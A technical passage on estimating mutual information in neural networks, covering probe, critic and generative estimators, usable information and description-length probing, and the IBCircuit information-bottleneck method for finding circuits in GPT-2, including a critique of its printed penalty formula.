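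Lower bounds can also rank the components of a network in the wrong order. If one head's code carries 0.6 bits about the label and another's carries 0.4, the second head may still carry more information about the label, because its compression may have lost more. The comparison is more convincing if the order stays the same with longer codes and new training runs, although longer codes bring back the problem of high dimension.

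## What do trained estimators add, and where do they fail?

Counting and nearest-neighbour methods fail in high dimensions because they treat each small region of the activation space separately, and most regions contain no samples. Trained estimators fit one model, usually a neural network, to all the samples, so what the model learns in one region can help in another. The simplest is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from activations.

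### What a probe guarantees

Suppose a probe reads an activation t and assigns a probability q(y|t) to each label y. Its cross-entropy, CE, is the average of −log₂ q(y|t) over activations and their correct labels. This average has two parts:

CE = H(Y|T) + average of D(p(y|t) ‖ q(y|t))

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for even a perfect predictor. The second is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, which cannot be negative. CE is therefore at least H(Y|T), and

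I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) ≥ H(Y) − CE

For a balanced yes/no label, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the probe's cross-entropy is 0.4 bits on examples outside its training set, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the label. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, so 0.4 bits appears as 0.28. The examples must be new because a large probe can memorise its training labels and reach a cross-entropy near zero, even when the activations carry no information about the label.

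The measured cross-entropy is an average over a finite sample, but its error is easy to control. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard confidence interval: if no example can cost more than F bits, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

If the probe never gives any label a probability below 1%, F is 6.64 bits. With 10,000 new examples, the error is then at most 0.09 bits with 95% confidence, so the guaranteed amount falls from 0.6 to 0.51 bits. This limit on the error doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A larger component may need a larger training set for a good probe, but a bad probe only loosens the bound.

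The bound can be loose even when the probe's answers are as accurate as possible. The neuron that matches a fair coin 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A probe that always follows the neuron but assigns 99% probability to its answers has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, so the bound is only 0.32 bits. Overconfidence accounts for the missing 0.21 bits, and recalibrating the probe's probabilities would recover them.

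Information about the whole input is much harder to measure than information about a label. To bound I(X;T) in the same way, the probe would have to assign a probability to every possible image or text given the activation. The researcher would also need H(X), which nobody knows for natural images or text, whereas H(Y) for a label follows from the class frequencies.

### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

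A critic is a network that assigns a single score to a pair, such as an input and an activation or the activations of two components, without modelling the inputs. Training raises the score for real pairs and lowers it for shuffled pairs, which combine an activation with a partner from a different example.

The best-known critic method, MINE, uses a bound by Donsker and Varadhan. Let P be the distribution of real pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs, so that D(P‖Q) is the mutual information. For any bounded score f, reweighting Q by e^f gives a new distribution:

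R = Q e^f / Z, where Z is the average of e^f over shuffled pairs

The divergence from P to Q then splits into the average of ln(R/Q) over real pairs and D(P‖R). Dropping the second term, which is never negative, leaves

I(T;Y) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

in nats. The two sides are equal when R = P, which requires

f(t,y) = ln [p(t,y) / (p(t)p(y))] + a constant

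An ideal critic learns the ratio of how often a pair occurs to how often it would occur by chance. In the coin example, this ratio is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. Its average over shuffled pairs is 1, so the second term of the bound is zero, and the first term equals the neuron's 0.53 bits.

InfoNCE, the other common method, turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question. It takes K real pairs and, for each activation, asks the critic to pick the true partner from all K candidates. With r as the critic's positive score, the estimate is

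average over i of log₂ [r(t_i,y_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j r(t_i,y_j))]

This equals log₂ K minus the critic's cross-entropy on the question, so it has the same form as the probe bound. The estimate can never exceed log₂ K, because the sum includes the true partner's own score, which limits the fraction to at most K. With 64 candidates, the limit is 6 bits, even if the variables share 100 bits.

The estimate falls short well before it reaches this ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that even a perfect critic cannot exceed

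I − log₂ [(2^I − 1)/K + 1]

If the true mutual information is 2 bits, InfoNCE can return at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. If it is 6 bits, the maximum with 64 candidates is 5.01 bits. Adding candidates raises the maximum, but the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the number of candidates.

### Why MINE is unstable

MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates can vary greatly. Suppose T and Y are identical and take 1,024 equally likely values, so they share 10 bits. The ideal ratio is 1,024 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatch. Its average over shuffled pairs should be 1, but only one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches. About 91% of batches of 100 shuffled pairs contain no match, which makes the sample average 0 and the estimate infinite.

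Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that this problem is general. If r is the true ratio, then its variance over shuffled pairs is the average of r over real pairs, minus 1. That is at least e^I − 1, with I in nats. With n shuffled pairs,

variance of the sample average ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

| True information | Smallest possible variance |
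|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/n |
| 10 bits | 1,023/n |
| 20 bits | about 1,000,000/n |

This is the variance with a perfect critic, so better training cannot remove it. For MINE's logarithm, the same limit holds as n becomes large. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, caps extreme ratios before averaging them. In their tests, capping reduced the variance by almost a factor of 100 compared with a related critic method. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

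### A limit on all guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos prove that no cleverer bound can solve the problem. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns N samples into a number and meets two conditions. It must work for every possible distribution, and its result must be no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then for any distribution the result is, with a probability of at least 96%, no more than

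2 ln N + 5 nats

That is 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the fact that a variable's entropy is at least as large as its information about anything else, so a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose a variable has an enormous number of rare values, and we replace them with a much shorter list that is still long enough that N samples rarely hit the same entry twice. The samples look alike, but the new variable's entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A procedure that must not overstate the new variable's entropy therefore cannot report more than this for the original. For the KL divergence between a known distribution and one known only from samples, McAllester and Stratos prove a tighter limit of ln N.

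The theorem matters for the information between an input and a layer, which can run to hundreds of bits, but hardly matters for labels, which usually have only a few bits of entropy. It rules out only guarantees that hold without assumptions about the data, so estimates of large amounts of information may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper's proof that a manageable number of samples is enough for accuracy.

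### Modelling the distribution

Generative estimators model the probabilities directly, but they don't guarantee a bound on the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos write the mutual information as H(A) − H(A|B) and train one model to predict A without B and another to predict A from B. Each model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, so the difference between the two can be higher or lower than the true mutual information.

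They compared this with critic methods on two normally distributed variables, each with 128 dimensions, using 128 samples per training step. All values are in nats.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies, Gaussian model | Difference of entropies, logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

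InfoNCE estimates don't rise above ln 128, or 4.85 nats. The generative estimates stay close to the true value, even with a logistic model that has the wrong shape for the data. But this was a favourable test, because each coordinate depended on only one other and the researchers tuned every method against the true value. On real text, the generative method estimated 55 bits of mutual information between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled translations it estimated −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so this result gives some idea of the error.

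The theorem does not apply to this method because the model relies on an assumption about values that do not appear in the samples. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong without anything in the data revealing it.

More flexible generative estimators use normalizing flows or diffusion models. A flow is an invertible network that turns complicated data into a simple distribution, such as a normal one. Since invertible maps preserve mutual information, the researcher can estimate it on the simpler data. A diffusion model learns how to remove noise from data, and in doing so learns the score, the direction in which a noisy point becomes more probable. MINDE, an estimator of this kind, learns the score of A with and without knowledge of B. The more B changes the score, the more information it carries:

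I(A;B) ≈ ½ ∫ average of ‖score given B − score without B‖² dt

where t measures the amount of noise. In practice the integral starts slightly above zero noise, so MINDE measures the information in slightly blurred data. For a deterministic network, where the true value may be infinite, the answer again depends on a noise level.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained estimator's accuracy can depend heavily on how the data are distributed. With 64 dimensions per variable and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE recovered about 100 nats from normally distributed data. It recovered only about 50 after each coordinate was made uniform with an invertible map, which does not change the mutual information.

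### What the newest estimators can do

Ryu and colleagues repaired InfoNCE by adding an answer to its multiple-choice question. InfoNCE considers only relative scores, so multiplying all the scores for one activation by ten changes nothing, and the critic learns the ratio only up to an unknown factor. In their version, InfoNCE-anchor, sometimes none of the candidates is the true partner. The critic assigns probabilities

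candidate j: r_j / (ν + Σ r), none of them: ν / (ν + Σ r)

where ν is a fixed positive number. Multiplying every score by ten now lowers the probability of "none of them", so only the true ratio gives the best predictions. The estimate is the average log ratio over real pairs, which has no ceiling at log₂ K.

InfoNCE-anchor gave the most accurate estimates overall in tests on normally distributed data, digit images and text representations, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits and batches of 64. On the protein data that Gowri and colleagues had used, its scores ranked an interacting ligand and receptor above a non-interacting pair 97% of the time, against 87% for their method. But its better estimates did not make it a better training objective. When Ryu and colleagues used it to train an image network, a linear probe on the resulting representations reached 65.7% accuracy, against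 66.0% with ordinary InfoNCE.

In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) separate the shape of each variable's distribution from the dependence between the variables. They use one flow per variable to make its distribution uniform. The joint distribution of the transformed variables is the vector copula, which describes only the dependence, and its negative differential entropy is the mutual information. They model the copula as a mixture of up to 32 simple components and choose the number by testing on held-out data.

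They tried this on representations of film reviews from two language models, which they first compressed to 16 dimensions. With 4,000 pairs, the results were:

| Language model | Approximate true value | Vector copula | MINE | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 13B | 2.1 | 2.01 | 1.83 | 1.64 |
| Llama-3 13B | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

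The copula method did better on Llama-3, but the critics did better on the more informative BERT data. Chen and colleagues suggest that critics can represent more complicated dependence, while a simpler copula model is easier to learn from few samples.

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains one network for all datasets instead of a separate model for each. The training set was 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information, each containing 10 to 500 samples of variables with 2 to 32 dimensions. The network then estimates mutual information for a new dataset in a single pass. With 300 to 500 samples from families of distributions seen in training, its mean squared error was 0.28, compared with 27 for the Kraskov nearest-neighbour method, 25 for MINDE and 32 for InfoNCE.

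On families of distributions it wasn't trained on, MIST's squared error rose to 8.8, compared with 43 for the Kraskov method. An error of 8.8 still means that a typical estimate is off by about 3 on a scale from 0 to 40. MIST also did poorly when both the family and the number of dimensions were new. Even a small attention head has 64 dimensions, which is more than MIST's training data covers, and real activations may not resemble any of the artificial families. A version of MIST that also returns uncertainty intervals was well calibrated on familiar data, but it isn't guaranteed to be on other data.

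The broadest comparison, by Foresti and colleagues in July 2026, found no method that was best in every test. To get realistic images with known mutual information, they paired images through a shared property, such as the digit shown. The table gives errors in nats at the highest mutual information in each test.

| Data | True value | MINE | MINDE | Kraskov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images paired by class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | too slow |
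| Digit images paired by brightness | 5 | 2.30 | 0.93 | too slow |
| Colour photographs, compressed to 16 dimensions | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Colour photographs, compressed to 512 dimensions | 2.3 | 0.02 | failed | too slow |

Nearest-neighbour methods beat critics on low-dimensional data, with a fraction of the computation. Critics worked in many dimensions when the data had already been through a good feature extractor, but failed completely on the raw pixels of colour photographs. Generative methods worked best when there was a lot of information in many dimensions, though they needed the most samples and sometimes broke down numerically. The photographs compressed by a feature extractor were an easy case because the pairs shared only their class, and an extractor that separates the classes already captures most of that shared information.

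Some errors come from mutual information itself. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which rises very quickly as ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues calculate that at 6.56 nats, ρ differs from 1 by about a millionth, which is close to the rounding error of standard 32-bit arithmetic.

A probe is usually enough to estimate the mutual information between a component and a label. Critics are more useful when two high-dimensional components share a few bits, preferably after compression. A layer may carry hundreds of bits about its input, and estimates of that much information depend heavily on the assumed model.

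### Information that a limited reader can use

Even a perfect estimator would return the constants and infinities that make I(X;T) uninformative in deterministic networks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the quantity instead of the estimator. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

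H_V(Y|T) = the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from T

H_V(Y) = the lowest cross-entropy that V can reach without T

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The predictor family V must include predictors that ignore T, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a label Y, H_V(Y) equals H(Y) as long as V can output the class frequencies. H(Y) minus a trained probe's cross-entropy is then a lower bound on usable information, which is itself a lower bound on mutual information.

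Usable information avoids the degeneracy because it can differ between inputs that have equal mutual information with the output. For example, the earlier neuron with weights from 1 to 2,048 carries 1 bit about each of its twelve binary inputs. A logistic probe can only make a label steadily more or less likely as the neuron's output rises. It recovers the whole bit for the input with weight 2,048, but practically nothing for the input with weight 1, which flips at every step of the output.

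Processing can also increase usable information, whereas the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information. Suppose the label is the xor of two neurons. A logistic probe on the pair gets 0 bits, because no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. If a neuron in the next layer computes the xor, the same probe gets 1 bit from it. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message may determine the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power learns far more from the decrypted one. This fits the common view that deep networks make information easier to use from layer to layer.

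Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error depends on the complexity of the family V, and for typical families it shrinks as 1/√N, even in high dimensions. Linear probes without a weight penalty also have an advantage over added noise. Rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't change the result, because the probe can undo the change.

For continuous targets, usable information can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If V consists of linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the share of variance explained (R²) times the target's variance, so multiplying the target by ten multiplies usable information by a hundred. This measure is still finite for a single tanh neuron with a continuous input, where mutual information is infinite.

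### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Probes trained on two components can perform equally well even if one needs far more training examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this difference. It measures how many bits a sender who has the labels and activations needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. If they already shared a probe, this would take −Σ log₂ q(y_i|t_i) bits, but they also have to agree on one.

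With an online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode and decode the next block. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes/no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each, because there is no trained probe yet.

| Labels sent | Component A, bits per label | Component B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
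| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 320 bits | 430 bits |

The final probes are equally good, so the ordinary probe bound is 0.8 bits per label for both components. The code is shorter for component A because its probe learns the relationship from fewer examples. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses this online code in its experiments.

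A variational code includes the probe's complexity in the description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that this length is the code length of the labels under the probe plus the KL divergence between two distributions over the probe's weights, one fitted to the data and one chosen beforehand. A probe that needs precisely tuned weights therefore adds more to the length. Voita and Titov found description length more informative and more stable than the results of standard probes.

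### Does the answer depend too much on the decoder?

These numbers depend on the probe as well as the network. Suppose one component is a pair of neurons whose XOR is the label, and another is a single neuron that matches the label 90% of the time. A logistic probe gets 0 bits from the first and 0.53 from the second. A probe with a small hidden layer gets 1 bit from the first and still 0.53 from the second, so the ranking reverses. A researcher could therefore choose the probe that supports a favoured conclusion.

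Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice as an advantage. Other estimators also depend on choices, such as bin width or the shape of a generative model, but their effect on the answer is easier to forget. Description length goes a little further because it favors a more powerful probe only when its better predictions outweigh its extra complexity. The code length still depends on the type of probe and, for an online code, on the order and size of the blocks.

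The choice of probe is less arbitrary if the probe resembles the part of the network that reads the activation. Apart from rescaling, attention heads and feed-forward layers in a transformer begin by applying a linear map to the residual stream, which is a good reason to try linear probes there. But a feed-forward layer then applies a nonlinear function and can compute something close to an xor, so a linear probe may underestimate what the network can extract. Using both a linear probe and a small network, with the same training data for every component, shows whether the ranking of components changes with the type of probe.

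## How can an information bottleneck pick out a circuit in a trained model?

Probes and other estimators measure a set of components that a researcher has already chosen. GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of attention heads, so nobody can measure them all to find the best one. A learned bottleneck searches by gradient descent instead. It mixes random noise into the components of a trained network and learns how much each one can take while the network's output stays nearly the same. The components that end up with the least noise form the circuit.

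### Noise in a single layer

The method began as a way to find which parts of a picture matter to an image classifier. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, freeze a trained network, choose one layer and replace each activation R in it with a mixture:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance as R, so later layers receive values in roughly their usual range. The gate λ ranges from 0, where only noise gets through, to 1, where the activation passes unchanged.

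Training adjusts the gates to minimise the cross-entropy on the correct class plus β times an upper bound on the information that Z keeps about R. In the more accurate of two versions, Schulz and colleagues fit the gates to one image at a time. They start with the gates almost fully open and take ten gradient steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise. Summing the bound over all filters at each location gives a heat map in bits. In a picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

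They compared their two versions with ten other methods on two image networks and came out ahead in five of six settings. One test used 11,849 photographs in which a box marks the object. For a box of n pixels, the test measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lay inside it. On the network ResNet-50, this share was 62% for the bottleneck and 47% for the best alternative.

A score of zero guarantees that the modified network did not need the information from that region. Schulz and colleagues note that the original network, without added noise, might still use it. For instance, if a picture shows several objects of the same class, the bottleneck may discard some of them because the others are enough.

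The modified network can also give different answers from the original. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the test images correctly, but with gates fitted to each image at the best-performing β, accuracy rose to 98.4%. Schulz and colleagues attribute the increase to the gates suppressing evidence for the wrong classes. The gates were fitted using the correct label Y, so for images that the original network gets wrong, the heat map shows what could support Y rather than what led to the network's prediction Ŷ.

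In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the same gates to BERT, an early transformer, and added up the information at each token. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original model. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction. They compared the bottleneck with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the real input, and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

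| Task | Random tokens | LIME | Integrated gradients | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI, matched) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

Jiang and colleagues' method did worse than both alternatives on news topics, although they describe it as better on all four datasets. The result also depended on where they inserted the noise. On film reviews, the scores were most meaningful after layers 1, 8 and 9 of BERT's twelve.

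Both methods restrict one layer and explain one input at a time, but a circuit requires a single selection across all layers that works for every prompt of a task. Gates can also select parts of a graph. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023), for example, adds noise to the nodes of an input graph to extract an informative subgraph. A transformer's components and connections also form a graph, so the same idea can apply to the model itself.

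### IBCircuit

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, place gates throughout a trained language model and train them all together. Let G be the activations of the complete model and C the noisy activations behind the gates. The objective is to minimise

−I(Ŷ;C) + β I(G;C)

The first term rewards information about the model's own output (Y in their paper). The second penalises all the information the circuit keeps. In the 1999 objective β multiplies the reward, but here it multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means a smaller circuit.

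The method has two versions. In the node version, each attention head has one gate, and its activation h becomes

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the head's activations on the current batch of prompts. Each λ is the same for every prompt and is the sigmoid of a trainable number, which keeps λ between 0 and 1.

In the edge version, each connection has a gate. A connection runs from a source (the token embeddings, a head or a feed-forward layer) to a later component that reads the residual stream. The receiving component gets the sum of all its gated inputs:

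ĥ_i = Σ_j [λ_ji h_j + (1 − λ_ji) ε_j]

A head's output can reach one later component clearly and another only as noise. A model has far more edges than nodes. *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them lead to heads, because every head has separate query, key and value inputs, each of which reads from all earlier components.

After training the gates, the researcher chooses a circuit size k and forms the circuit from the k nodes or edges with the largest λ. Bian and colleagues trained node gates for 1,300 passes through the data and edge gates for 3,000.

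### A lower bound on what the circuit says about the output

Neither mutual information can be computed exactly, so the training loss replaces each with a bound. For the first term, the rest of the network acts as a probe: it reads the noisy activations and assigns probabilities to the next token. Let p be the complete model's probabilities for a prompt and q the noisy model's. The cross-entropy between them is H(p) + D(p‖q), and the probe bound becomes

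I(Ŷ;C) ≥ H(Ŷ) − average of [H(p) + D(p‖q)]

H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and H(p) is the model's remaining uncertainty on a given prompt. The gates affect neither, so training only has to reduce D(p‖q), the divergence between the two models' predictions.

The bound printed by Bian and colleagues omits H(Ŷ). Suppose the complete model answers "Mary" on half of the prompts and "John" on the other half, always with certainty. Then H(Ŷ) is 1 bit and H(p) is zero. If the divergence averages 0.2 bits, the correct bound is 0.8 bits, but the printed one is −0.2 bits. Since the printed bound is never positive and mutual information is never negative, the bound can't be used to measure mutual information. It still works as a training objective because the missing term is constant.

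Even the corrected bound assumes that everything relevant to the output passes through a gate. In the node version, the embeddings and feed-forward layers have no gates, so any information about the answer in the last token bypasses the circuit. This probably matters little when prompts end in the same word regardless of the answer, because information from earlier positions can reach the last one only through attention heads, which all have gates.

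### An upper bound on what the circuit keeps

The penalty, I(G;C), is the average KL divergence between the noisy activations for one input and their distribution over all inputs. That overall distribution is unknown, so Bian and colleagues use a fixed reference distribution, as Schulz and colleagues did. This can only raise the average:

average of D(p(c|g) ‖ r(c)) = I(G;C) + D(p(c) ‖ r(c)) ≥ I(G;C)

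where r is the reference. It treats all components as independent and normally distributed, each with its usual mean and variance.

The cost of one gate then has a simple formula. Take a single number h from a component with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z = (h − μ)/σ be its standardised value. Once h is known, the only randomness left is the noise, so the mixture is normal with mean λh + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the KL divergence is

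ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / 2s₂² − ½

Here s₁/s₂ = 1 − λ, and the means differ by λσz. Substituting these gives

cost = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1] / 2 nats

Since μ and σ come from the same batch as h, z² averages 1. If h is normally distributed, the true information is ½ ln[1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²].

| Gate λ | Average cost (nats) | True information for a normal activation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
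| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The gap at λ = 0.5 arises because an equal mixture of signal and independent noise has half the variance of the original activation, so it does not match the reference distribution. The penalty grows to infinity as the gate opens fully, just as the information is infinite in an ordinary network with continuous activations.

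For a normal activation, the bound is therefore close. For other activations it can be very loose. Setting the average of z² to 1 reduces the cost to

average cost = −ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ)

which depends only on the gate. If a head's output is a single number that takes just two values, it carries at most 0.69 nats (1 bit), but at λ = 0.99 it still costs 4.60. A head that tracks names and a head that tracks punctuation cost the same at the same gate setting and number of dimensions. The penalty works as a price on open gates, and any difference between the heads' final gates comes from how much their noise disturbs the output.

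The shape of this penalty matters when heads duplicate each other. Suppose two heads always output the same number h, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and later layers add the two outputs.

| Gates | Signal in the sum | Standard deviation of the noise | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.9h | 1.00σ | 2.21 nats |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | h | 0.71σ | 0.89 nats |

Two half-open gates deliver a stronger signal with less noise, for less than half the penalty. Training therefore tends to leave the gates on both copies partly open instead of choosing one copy. The threshold then keeps both, drops both or separates them by a negligible difference, even if one copy would have been enough.

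As in the 1999 objective, no selection scores better than keeping nothing when β, the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, is 1 or more. Yet Bian and colleagues used a weight of 1 for heads and still found useful circuits, probably because their printed loss divides the penalty by the number of components. With 144 heads, a weight of 1 on the average penalty is equivalent to 1/144 on the total.

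This also limits a theorem in their appendix. Let N be a part of the model's activations that is independent of the output. They show that

I(N;C) ≤ I(G;C) − I(Ŷ;C)

so minimising the objective at β = 1 limits the irrelevant information in the circuit. The argument is that C's information about N and about Ŷ must both fit within its information about G, and independence prevents any overlap between them. But a circuit with every gate closed satisfies the inequality perfectly, and the effective weight in the experiments was probably much lower than 1.

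### The printed penalty does not work

The formula that Bian and colleagues print for the total penalty differs from the cost derived above:

penalty = −(ln A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/2n

where A = −Σ(1 − λ_i), B = Σ λ_i z_i and n is the number of components. Every gate is below 1, so A is negative and has no real logarithm.

The paper's appendix gives the correct penalty for a single component and goes wrong only when it adds the penalties up. It replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and sums of squares with squares of sums. Removing the minus sign from A does not fix this. For two half-open gates with z = 1 and z = −1, the correct penalty is 0.44 nats each, but the formula without the minus sign has A = 1 and B = 0, so it gives a total of zero. For 144 closed gates, which let nothing through, the correct total is zero, but the same formula gives about 72.

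A penalty of this kind would push gates open. In the experiments, however, increasing the penalty's weight made the gates smaller on average and moved the output further from the original, as the correct penalty would. The code for the experiments therefore probably uses something close to the correct formula, but a reader who implements the printed one will get a different method.

### The methods it competes with

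Most other methods for finding circuits pair a clean prompt that produces the behaviour with a corrupted prompt that does not. In activation patching, a researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt. The change in the output is the component's score.

ACDC (automated circuit discovery) tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. It removes an edge if doing so raises the average KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026). The search is slow because each candidate edge requires another run of the model.

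Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. For an edge from u to v, the estimate multiplies the change in u's activation by the gradient of the task metric at v:

score(u → v) = (clean activation of u − corrupted activation of u) · gradient at v

The edge version, EAP, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), but its linear approximation can miss interactions between components. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, so the estimate depends less on any single point.

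Subnetwork probing is the method most similar to IBCircuit. Both learn a mask by gradient descent, but subnetwork probing penalises the probability that a mask entry is nonzero, while IBCircuit penalises an information bound. Edge Pruning does something similar with gates on edges.

Bian and colleagues argue that patching treats components as independent, whereas a circuit works as a whole. Their objection holds when two heads are active and either is enough to produce the right answer. Patching only one of them changes nothing, so a method that scores components separately would discard both. The objection applies less to ACDC, which tests the second head after removing the first head's edges. The answer then depends on the second head, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the search determines which head ACDC keeps.

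Bian and colleagues also argue that IBCircuit saves the work of designing corrupted prompts for each new task, because it needs only clean ones. Adding noise to a component is still an intervention, although they contrast the method with "traditional causal interventions" in the published abstract. The difference is that IBCircuit uses random noise as the replacement value instead of an activation from a chosen prompt.

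### Results on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on two tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, the raw score of "Mary" minus that of "John". In Greater-Than, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The metric is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. For both tasks, they also measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

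The competing methods for selecting heads were subnetwork probing, attribution patching and a version of ACDC adapted to score nodes. Those for selecting edges were ACDC and EAP.

| Test | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the heads in the published circuit | IBCircuit best | ACDC better than IBCircuit |
| Preserving the behaviour with a limited number of heads | IBCircuit better with few heads, worse with more than 90 | About equal to ACDC with more than 70 heads, worse with fewer |
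| Preserving the behaviour with a limited number of edges | IBCircuit better than ACDC and EAP | IBCircuit better than ACDC and EAP |

The edge results are the strongest. On Greater-Than, the probability difference stayed above 50% and the KL divergence below 0.15 even with very few edges. Bian and colleagues suggest that IBCircuit does worse with heads on this task because there is no single correct answer. That explanation is not very convincing, since the training loss compares whole probability distributions and the edge version does well on the same task.

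KL divergence measures a circuit's agreement with the complete model better than logit difference does. Bian and colleagues treat a larger logit difference as better, but removing heads that favour the wrong name would make a circuit prefer "Mary" more strongly than the complete model does, without making it a more accurate account of the model.

Agreement with a published circuit is even weaker evidence, because more than one circuit may reproduce the behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if its accuracy is at most a small tolerance below the full model's, and calls circuits non-unique if two different ones are faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that moderate overlap between circuits does not predict faithfulness.

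To test how IBCircuit scales, Bian and colleagues ran the IOI task on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 edges. They kept between 30,000 and 70,000 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1%. In this range, IBCircuit achieved a better logit difference than EAP. They also compared IBCircuit with EAP-IG and appear to regard the two as about equal, though the sentence reporting this names EAP twice.

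### What each part of the loss contributes

Removing one term of the loss at a time shows that most of the selection comes from matching the model's output rather than from the information penalty. On IOI, gates trained without the penalty recovered the published heads only slightly less well than gates trained on the full loss. Gates trained on the penalty alone did far worse, because nothing then connects them to the task.

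Bian and colleagues also replaced parts of their method with parts of subnetwork probing and tested the modified versions on the Greater-Than task. Subnetwork probing's penalty did about as well as the information penalty for circuits of fewer than 20 heads, but clearly worse for larger ones. Its mask, which can turn components off completely, did better than Gaussian noise on the probability metric for circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, but worse for larger ones.

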